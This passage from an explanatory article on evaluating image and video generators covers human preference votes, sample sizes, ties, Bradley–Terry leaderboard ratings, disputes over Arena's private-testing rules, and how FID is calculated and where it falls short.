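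Researchers who test many rivals or criteria also need a stricter significance threshold. Five rivals and two criteria require ten tests. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 0.05 level is 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

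### How many votes a comparison needs

Lee gives the standard formula for the number of decisive votes needed to detect a preference:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, $\alpha$ is the significance threshold and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a 5% threshold and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, which sum to 2.8. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% therefore takes 2.8² / (4 × 0.05²), or about 780 decisive votes.

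| True win rate among decisive votes | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 50 | 65 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes. Ties add to the total, so if a quarter of comparisons end in a tie, 780 decisive votes require about 1,040 comparisons. The 2024 motion study used 50 prompts. With one decisive vote on each prompt, a test of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

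Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 decisive votes and putting its result into the formula. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full study would need 731 votes for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 69%. If the true rate were 69%, about 75 votes would be enough, while at 50% there would be no preference to detect. A pilot can reveal a very large difference, but it is a poor guide to how many votes a small one requires. It is safer to decide in advance what the smallest worthwhile difference is and plan for that.

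Small differences are common in image comparisons too. Lee examined 5,016 combinations of a prompt and two models in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image preferences. In 14.2% of them, the win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%. Some of these combinations had only ten decisive votes, so the figure is rough.

### When several labellers judge the same prompt

The sign test and the Wilson interval assume independent votes. Votes on the same pair of images are related, because if model B has drawn a hand with seven fingers, nearly everyone will vote for model A. A second vote on that pair adds little information about which model is better in general. With $m$ votes on each prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between votes on the same prompt, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

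$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If ten labellers judge each of 50 prompts and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 500 votes are equivalent to only 135 independent ones. The margin of error is then 8.4 points, not the 4.4 you would get by treating all 500 votes as independent. Even with unlimited labellers, those 50 prompts would be equivalent to at most 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent votes.

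For a fixed number of votes, it is therefore better to use more prompts with one vote each. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), a study of ratings for text summaries, likewise found that studies have more power when they collect only one judgement of each summary. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends more workers per item, but as a way to enlarge studies that are too small. In its simulations, a study with three workers and 100 items, the most common design at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2019, could reliably detect only large effects. Measuring agreement between labellers also requires several votes per prompt.

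Researchers can allow for related votes by resampling, also known as bootstrapping. To resample by prompt, they take these steps:

1. Draw 50 prompts at random from the 50 in the study, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the votes on each prompt drawn, and recalculate the win rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

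Resampling by labeller works the same way, except that each draw picks a person and keeps all of that person's votes. This shows how much the result might change with new people, while resampling prompts shows how much it might change with new prompts and the same people. The choice depends on whether the researchers want to generalise to new people or new prompts, and a claim about both requires resampling both.

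The number of labellers matters even when the number of votes stays the same, because with only a few labellers, one person's unusual taste can move the result. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and statistical power dropped sharply when only a few people supplied all the judgements.

The *Vorch-Human* result above shows that a reasonable number of votes can come from only a few videos. Its percentages match 33 wins, 65 ties and 22 losses. These add up to 120 judgements, the number ten labellers would produce on the study's 12 multi-person videos. Resampling by prompt would treat the sample as 12 videos. On Arena, however, Lee found that almost every vote on a given pair of models had its own prompt, so allowing for repeated prompts changed nothing. That check did not cover repeated votes by the same person.

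### What a tie can mean

Labellers may declare a tie because both outputs are good, both are bad, they can't see a difference, or they don't want to spend time looking for one. Studies also define ties differently. In *Vorch-Human*, "same" means no perceptible difference. In *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025), it means equal quality, "either good or bad", so two very different outputs can tie.

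The tie rate doesn't show whether two models are evenly matched. If labellers prefer A in 50 of 100 comparisons and B in the other 50, the models are even with no ties. If they prefer each model in 5 comparisons and call the other 90 ties, the models are just as even, but a user would rarely notice which one produced an image.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ties between language models indicate equal ability. The team used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Rating systems usually move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. The team ran four such systems through the votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings, and then repeated the process without updating after ties.

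Ignoring ties improved the rating systems' prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict ties. With Elo, the chess rating system, accuracy on the image-reading models rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings made little difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps. They conclude that a draw is more informative about the prompt than about the models, since any model can answer an easy question.

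Later analyses suggest that tie rates also depend on which models are compared. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes and unrelated models in 35%, across 1.8 million Arena votes. Pairs with more similar wording also tied more often. Closeness in rating did not fully explain the gap between related and unrelated models, so similar outputs seem to cause ties in their own right. Lee found that pairs tied less often when the stronger model had a larger lead (correlation −0.575). The median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Lee's result covers only 34 pairs, many of them badly mismatched, which may be why closeness appears to matter more there than in the data of Tang and colleagues.

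Tang and colleagues also treated all draws alike, although Arena's voters had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes between language models whose versions never changed, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed the same. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes by the same person.

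Their explanation is a simple model of the voter. If $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then

$$\text{both bad if } \max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

As people got used to better models, they became harder to satisfy, either because $r$ rose or because they noticed more flaws. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so the ranking was stable.

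Raw win rates from different years are hard to compare, even for the same two models, because the share of "both are bad" votes can change. Suppose one model always wins 60% of decisive votes, and ordinary ties make up 20% of all votes. If the "both are bad" share rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, that model's raw win rate falls from 39% to 34%, although neither model has changed.

The evidence for impatient labellers comes from opinion surveys. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that people with the least education were the most likely to choose "no opinion". This fits the theory that such an option lets some people skip the effort of forming an answer. It is uncertain whether a tie button has the same effect on people comparing images, but if labellers choose ties much faster than they cast other votes, some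 of those ties probably reflect impatience.

People also make the opposite error and report a preference between identical samples. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, notes that a sizable proportion of people do this in taste tests even when they can answer "no preference". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) measured this tendency with identical "placebo" pairs of crisps, orange juice and biscuits in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*. A similar control for generative models is to show labellers two outputs from the same model. People may have real preferences between those outputs, but the tie rate shows how often they pick a winner when the models are identical.

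### How skipped pairs change the result

Skipped pairs create a similar problem, because a paper can count them or leave them out. Suppose the 100 comparisons between A and B came from 140 pairs, of which labellers skipped 40. Model A's raw win rate is 45% of the judged pairs but only 32% of all pairs, and its lead falls from 15 points to 11. The decisive win rate is 60% either way, but this stability doesn't make it more reliable, because it excludes the 40 skipped pairs.

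If labellers had judged those pairs, A's preference score would have been between 41%, if A lost them all, and 70%, if it won them all. The true score is probably much nearer the middle, but this range shows how much depends on the assumption that skipped pairs resemble the others. They often don't, since people tend to skip pairs in which both outputs failed. In the motion data of Sheng and colleagues, labellers rated one motion "much better" in 45% of the pairs with a preference, but in only 28% of all pairs, because they had skipped more than a third.

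### When a near-even split shows that models are equal

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes reading it that way as a common mistake across the sciences. Model A's 60% was not significant, but A could easily be much better than B.

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim that two models are equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, for example 5 points either side of 50%. They then use one test to check whether the data rule out a win rate below 45% and another to check whether the data rule out a win rate above 55%. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the models are equivalent for practical purposes. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* gives a simpler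 version of the rule, in which the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the chosen range.

In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), Berman, Naiman and colleagues trained a "student" model to reproduce in one step the images that a "teacher" model makes in 79. On 64 × 64 pixel images of faces, the student's FID was 6.54 and the teacher's was 2.47, so FID clearly favoured the teacher. Thirty people then compared ten pairs of collages, each pair showing 36 faces from the student beside 36 from the teacher, and chose the more realistic collage in each pair. They were told to choose at random if they saw no difference. The student won 55% of the 300 choices. The paper describes the choices as almost random and infers that people found it hard to see meaningful differences.

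If the 300 choices were independent, the sign test would give a p-value of about 0.09 and the 95% interval would run from 49% to 61%. The data are therefore consistent with equal models and also with a clear preference for the student. The 90% interval would run from 50% to 60%, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a range of 45% to 55% and only just pass one with a range of 40% to 60%.

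The choices were not independent, though, because each pair of collages received 30 votes. If votes on the same pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the 300 choices would be worth about 77 independent ones, and the 90% interval would widen to between 46% and 64%, which fails even the wider test. Ten collages are also a small sample of what each model can produce, and a few badly distorted faces could decide the vote on a whole collage.

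The instruction to choose at random makes the result still harder to interpret. Perhaps 80% of choices were guesses and the student won three quarters of the rest, which also gives 55%. Or perhaps everyone had a real preference, but their tastes differed. A tie option would have helped separate these cases. The result is evidence against the large advantage for the teacher that the FID scores might suggest, but it doesn't show that the two models are indistinguishable.

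Demonstrating equality takes slightly more votes than detecting a difference of the same size. If two models are equal, showing that the win rate lies between 45% and 55% with 80% power takes about 860 independent decisive votes. Even then, the result means only that people prefer each model about equally often, which may be because half of the labellers love one style and half love the other. ASTM, which publishes testing standards, notes in its standard for consumer preference tests that the method doesn't address whether people perceive two samples as different.

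### Win rates and the size of an improvement

A win rate measures how often people prefer a model's outputs, not how much better those outputs are. If model A produces the same pictures as model B but with slightly sharper edges, and everyone notices and prefers them, A wins 100% of the votes for a tiny improvement. If A instead matches B except that it fixes a serious fault in one picture in ten, it wins 10% of the votes and ties the rest. Users may care far more about the second improvement.

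Graded answers recover some of this information. *SmartDirector* compared a video model of that name with a rival, Dreamina, on a five-step scale and then merged the steps into wins, ties and losses. SmartDirector won 63% of the votes on overall quality and 50% of those on keeping characters' identities consistent. The difference between the two criteria is larger in the original answers, where SmartDirector was rated "significantly better" in 39% of all votes on overall quality and 25% of those on identity. The original answers also show that SmartDirector often lost by a wide margin, since 61% of the votes Dreamina won on overall quality rated it "significantly better".

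### Win rates against different baselines

A win rate depends on the opponent, so win rates against different opponents don't show which model is better. When labellers judged how well images matched their prompts, StruPO's raw win rate was 64% against BeautifulPrompt and 36% against Promptist. If two papers had reported these figures for two different models, readers might have concluded that the first was far better.

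Win and loss rates against the same opponent may not be comparable if the prompts differ. Against VisualPrompter, StruPO won 62% of comparisons and lost 17% on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users of an image generator. On prompts from COCO, a collection of image captions, it won 31% and lost 36%.

Even with the same prompts and labellers, pairwise win rates can form a cycle. Suppose labellers rank three models in the order A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. Someone who saw only the first two results would wrongly expect A to beat C. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* examines the same problem in medical trials.

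Real votes show smaller departures of this kind. Bakshi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, a language model, won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. The two models' results against shared opponents implied a rate of 60.3%. An indirect comparison can therefore identify the right winner but misstate the win rate by several points, which is too imprecise for judging whether a new version is a few points better than the old one.

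## From pairwise votes to a ranking of many models

A leaderboard with 80 image models has 3,160 possible pairs, and voters may never compare some of them. Overall win rates would not rank the models fairly, because a model's win rate depends on its opponents. Most public leaderboards instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image model a single strength and estimates all the strengths together.

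### The Bradley–Terry model

The method assumes that odds multiply. If people choose model A over B at odds of 3 to 2, and B over C at odds of 4 to 1, they should choose A over C at odds of 3/2 × 4, or 6 to 1. This holds whenever each model *i* has a positive number $\pi_i$ and the odds that *i* beats *j* are $\pi_i/\pi_j$. In this example the numbers are 6, 4 and 1. Writing $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}$ and solving for the probability gives

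$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between their strengths, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every strength changes nothing, and each leaderboard's operators choose their own zero point. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe an equivalent assumption, that the difference a voter perceives between two models varies randomly around the true difference, following a logistic distribution.

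To fit the strengths, researchers look for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, the probability of all the votes, known as the likelihood, is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i<j} P(i \succ j)^{w_{ij}} \, P(j \succ i)^{w_{ji}}$$

At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In this invented example, three models have met unequally often.

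| Pair | Votes | Result | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 62–38 | 62% | 60% |
| B against C | 200 | 162–38 | 81% | 80% |
| A against C | 14 | 10–4 | 71% | 86% |

A beat B in their head-to-head votes, but B has the highest overall win rate, with 200 wins in 300 votes (67%) to A's 72 in 114 (63%). Two thirds of B's votes were against C, the weakest model.

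*Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* studies a simple way to find the strengths, which starts with every $\pi_i$ at 1 and repeatedly applies

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

where $W_i$ is the model's total number of wins and $n_{ij}$ the number of votes between *i* and *j*. After one round, A has 1.26, B 1.33 and C 0.39, which are just their overall win rates doubled. The second round takes the opponents into account and puts A ahead, at 1.53 to B's 1.30. The values settle in the ratio 6 : 4 : 1. These strengths predict 60 wins for A against B and 12 against C, which add up to A's actual 72. The fit is worst for A against C, but with only 14 votes, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad for A about one time in eight.

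The Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression with one row per vote, as *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers to scientific questions, explains. Each row has 1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all others. Elo updates ratings after every result, so its final ratings depend on the order of the votes. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order has no effect. But it needs a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other, and it cannot give a finite strength to a model that has never lost.

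### Two ways to include ties

The formula above does not account for ties. Chatbot Arena, the original version of Arena, counted each tie as half a win for each model. Two older extensions of the formula give ties their own probability.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that voters declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold $\eta$. With $\nu = e^{\eta} \ge 1$,

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i + \nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

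Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of strengths, whatever the number of ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces this requirement to a general axiom about choice and notes that Rao and Kupper's formula violates it. Davidson's version has a tie parameter $\delta \ge 0$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \delta\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \delta\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}$$

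Both reduce to Bradley–Terry without ties ($\nu = 1$ or $\delta = 0$), and both make ties most likely between equally strong models. But they can give different ratings for the same votes. Suppose one model beats another 45 to 30, as in the previous section's example. The table shows its lead in rating points, on the scale explained below, for three numbers of ties.

| Ties | Half a win each | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
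|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 25 | 53 | 56 | 70 |
| 75 | 35 | 47 | 70 |

When there are only two models, Davidson's method estimates the gap in their strengths from the decisive votes alone. On a leaderboard, all pairs share one tie parameter, so ties also affect the estimated strengths. If two models tie more often than their gap predicts, their estimated strengths move closer together.

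A single tie parameter does not describe real votes well. Ameli and colleagues found that both extensions misjudged ties on Chatbot Arena by more than 10%. Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs, based on how often each model tends to tie, cut the error by two orders of magnitude. This fits the finding by Bakshi and colleagues that versions of the same model tie unusually often.

### The rating scale and its margins of error

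Leaderboards convert strengths to the scale of chess ratings, on which a gap of $\Delta$ points predicts a win rate of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A 10-point gap predicts a 51% win rate for the higher-rated model, a 100-point gap 64%, and a 400-point gap 91%. If a site counts ties as half-wins, these percentages include those half-wins and are not shares of decisive votes. Scores from different sites are not comparable, because each site has its own zero point and its own set of opponents. For example, *Z-Image* (2025) reports a score of 1,161 for its model on Artificial Analysis, but this can't be used to predict how the model would compare with one rated 1,161 on Arena.

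In a snapshot of Arena's text-to-image leaderboard from 4 September 2026, the open model FLUX.2-dev scored 1133 ± 14, and a version that Ban and colleagues had tuned with rewards learned from human votes and checklists scored 1202 ± 13. At a gap of 69 points, people should prefer the tuned version about 60% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a margin of √(14² + 13²), or about 19 points, so the predicted rate lies between 57% and 62%, far enough above 50% to show that the tuning helped.

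The tuned model's rank is less certain. Its interval runs from 1189 to 1215 and overlaps those of Ideogram-4 (1204 ± 4) and Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro (1191 ± 6), so it could be better or worse than either. But overlap does not prove that two models are equal. For example, the intervals 1200 ± 13 and 1180 ± 13 overlap, but the difference between the scores is 20 ± 18, which excludes zero.

Arena also shows the range of ranks each model could hold. On 5 June 2026, it listed a Recraft model in 14th place at 1169 ± 11, after 2,508 votes, with a possible rank from 11th to 20th. A model's range comes from counting the models whose intervals lie entirely above or below its own. More votes narrow the intervals but cannot separate models that people like equally. In late October, the models that Arena ranked 48th to 53rd had between about 64,000 and 268,000 votes each, yet all six had the same range, from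 46th to 54th.

A model's rank can be certain even when its advantage is small. The top two models in the October ranking scored 1427 ± 5 and 1401 ± 5, so first place was not in doubt, but the leader would win only about 54% of votes against the runner-up.

### Cycles that no ranking can represent

A fit that gives each model a single strength cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. Every model wins 100 of its 200 votes, so the fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair. More votes would shrink the margins of error around the strengths, but all three predictions would still be wrong by 10 percentage points.

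The ranking then depends on how often each pair meets. If the site collects 300 votes on A against B (180 to 120) and leaves the other pairs at 100, A ends up 20 points above C, and C 20 points above B, even though C beat A and B beat C. To correct for this, Arena gives less weight to votes on frequently shown pairs. Its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that this keeps scores unbiased however often models appear. In the example, the weights would restore the three-way tie.

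Weighting cannot help when a model is removed from the ranking. A leads B by 70 points without C but is level with B when C is included, even though the votes between A and B are the same. Cycles this strong may be rare, since the indirect estimate for the two Llama models in the previous section was off by only about four percentage points.

### Different prompts and different tastes

A more common problem is that the overall ranking depends on the mix of prompts. In Arena's category rankings of January 2026, for instance, FLUX.2-dev did well on text rendering and commercial design but poorly on portraits. If model A wins 70% of votes against model B on portraits and 40% on posters, it wins 55% overall when the two are equally common, but only 46% when posters make up four fifths of the prompts.

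Separate rankings solve this, but each one has fewer votes. That matters little for a large site. By 29 November 2026, Arena's ranking for art prompts alone had 953,510 votes. Its top two models were 4 points apart, which predicts that the higher-ranked model would win 50.6% of the time against the other.

Voters' tastes are harder to separate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A in four votes out of five, and the other 40% prefer B just as strongly. A wins 56% of votes overall and leads by 42 Elo points, but it is the wrong choice for two people in five. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's released chatbot votes include the language, task and date but not the voter's identity. Outside researchers can therefore split the votes by language but cannot track one person's taste across votes.

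Even a taste that nearly everyone shares can distort a ranking of image quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces, by fidelity or by aesthetic preference, and then rate how attractive each face was. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The team used the rankings to simulate a contest between the less attractive photographs and the more attractive generated faces, and the generated faces won by 124 points. When the photographs were the more attractive ones, they won by only 12 points.

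The difference in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first contest and 10 in the second, so the two are not symmetrical. Ranking an image highly may also have led people to rate its face as more attractive. Still, people favoured attractive faces even when choosing between two real photographs, and even when told to judge fidelity. A model could therefore raise its score by making everyone better looking, including people whom the prompt describes as plain.

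### The Leaderboard Illusion and the operators' reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules also favoured some companies. They studied Arena's chatbot leaderboard using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

Their main objection is to private testing. Arena let companies enter several unreleased versions under anonymous names and later publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Each score includes some luck, and the highest of several scores probably had good luck. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated strength of version *k*, and all *N* versions are equally good, then

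$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

The size of this effect is in dispute. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

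The operators' figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. Image models with about 3,000 votes on Arena have a margin of error of roughly ±10 points, or a standard error of 5. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good models scores on average 2.25 standard errors too high, which is also about 11 points. An extra 11 points would raise a win rate from 50% to only 51.6%, but it can change a model's rank, since 11 points separated 18th place from 25th on the June 2026 image leaderboard.

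Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The operators answer that the intervals overlap, and they are right that chance explains the difference, since 17 points is well within the combined margin of about 30. But a company could exploit such chance differences by publishing only the better score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of 38 points, which is slightly above the margin of 34. In this case, picking the higher score may have identified a version that voters really prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The benefit is smaller if the version suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users.

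Meta's Llama 4 entry shows this risk. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version, and Arena said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised Arena's first reply to Singh and colleagues for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

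Another objection is that companies get unequal access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replies that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. Uneven exposure need not bias the scores, but it gives some companies more prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

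Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard is graded by a language model and uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues cite its 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But that correlation was measured on existing models, and a model trained on Arena prompts could improve on ArenaHard without improving as much in human votes. The experiment shows that the data help a model on ArenaHard, but it doesn't measure how many points they add on Arena.

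Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This matters for the scores because a retired model's votes come from comparisons with older opponents on older prompts.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It publishes a list of retired models, and since September 2025 its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce the effect of luck in the original score. But Arena still lets a company test several versions privately and shares the results only with that company, while Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to set a fixed limit on private versions and publish every score.

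### What has happened on image and video leaderboards

Singh and colleagues did not study image generators, so their counts of private versions don't measure how common private testing is among them. Arena's current rules on private testing also cover image models. Ban and colleagues entered two tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev and reported both scores, 1190 and 1202. Their ties to Arena give them an interest in a good result, although the voting was blind.

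How a company hosts a model can change its score more than private testing does. Nvidia's two Cosmos3 image models joined the leaderboard in June 2026, at 1062 and 1052. In August, Arena switched from scoring versions hosted by another company, fal.ai, to scoring versions hosted by Nvidia. By late October, the two models stood at 1164 and 1151. A gain of about 100 points corresponds to a 64% win rate against the earlier entry. The timing suggests that the change in hosting caused most of the rise.

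Changes to voting rules also affect comparisons over time. In January 2026, Arena began removing duplicate votes from its image and video rankings. Its video ranking had also included votes by Discord community members on clips that other people had requested, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person may value different things from someone who only watches the clip.

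Two leaderboards can also rank the same models in opposite orders. *Z-Image* reports that Alibaba's own Qwen-Image scored 1008 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 986 on a voting site run by Alibaba. In Arena's art ranking of November 2026, GPT Image 1 was 58th and Qwen-Image 71st. The gap on Alibaba's site is about as large as its margin of error, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The voters also differ. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Alibaba's site relies on just over 200 evaluators from various professions, while Arena is open to anyone.

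## How FID is computed and what it cannot detect

Researchers can compute FID from a set of real images and a set of generated ones, without the thousands of votes that an Arena score requires. FID compares only the average and spread of the two sets' embeddings. Very different sets of images can share both, so a low FID does not guarantee good images.

### The calculation in three steps

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The calculation has three steps:

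1. Resize each image to 299 × 299 pixels and pass it through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of a collection called ImageNet. Near its output, the network produces an 8 × 8 grid of values for each of 2,048 features. Averaging each grid gives an embedding of 2,048 numbers.
2. Calculate the mean of each feature over all the real images, and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Do the same for the generated images, of which Heusel and colleagues used 50,000.
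3. Put the two means and the two covariance matrices into the Fréchet formula.

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real embeddings, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the means, and the second compares the spreads and is zero when the covariance matrices are equal. Their sum is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions, or bell curves in many dimensions.

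A full comparison would also include higher-order averages, such as the averages of the cubed features. Heusel and colleagues kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". They chose the Gaussian because it adds the least structure beyond a given mean and covariance.

They also wrote that FID is "consistent with increasing disturbances and human judgment". Their evidence came from damaging celebrity photographs with random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks, or by replacing some of them with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every increase in damage. The Inception Score, an older metric that doesn't compare generated images with real ones, sometimes stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

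This test used no human raters. Most people would agree that a heavily blurred face looks worse than a slightly blurred one, so the result supports FID as a measure of obvious damage. But it doesn't show that FID can rank two good generators as people would, and researchers now often use FID for such rankings.

### A worked example with one feature

With a single feature, the covariance matrices are just the variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$. The second term becomes $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, so the formula simplifies to

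$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

The table compares three invented models with real images on one feature, which has a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in the real images. The last column shows how many outputs would be unusual, meaning more than 2 away from the real mean, if the feature followed a bell curve for each model.

| Source | Mean | Spread | FID | Unusual outputs |
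|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Shifted model | 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 | 5.5% |
| Narrow model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.1% |
| Wide model | 0 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 15.3% |

The shifted model has a better FID than the narrow model, although almost every output of the narrow model is typical of real images. Labellers who judge one output at a time might well prefer the narrow model. FID correctly penalizes the narrow model for its lack of variety.

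The wide model has the same FID as the narrow one for the opposite reason, because its outputs vary too much.

With more than one feature, the covariance also captures combinations. Imagine one feature that responds to beaks and another that responds to feathers, with a correlation of 0.8 in real photographs. A model could match the mean and spread of each feature but produce beaks and feathers independently of each other. If both features have a spread of 1, its FID is

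$$(\sqrt{1.8} - 1)^2 + (\sqrt{0.2} - 1)^2 \approx 0.42$$

where 1.8 and 0.2 are the eigenvalues of the real covariance matrix, the variances along its two main directions. FID can therefore detect some wrong combinations even when each feature looks right on its own.

### Different images with the same mean and covariance

If a real feature follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model that produces only −1 and +1, equally often, has outputs with the same mean and standard deviation. Its FID is therefore zero, even though it never produces values near 0, where real values are most common.

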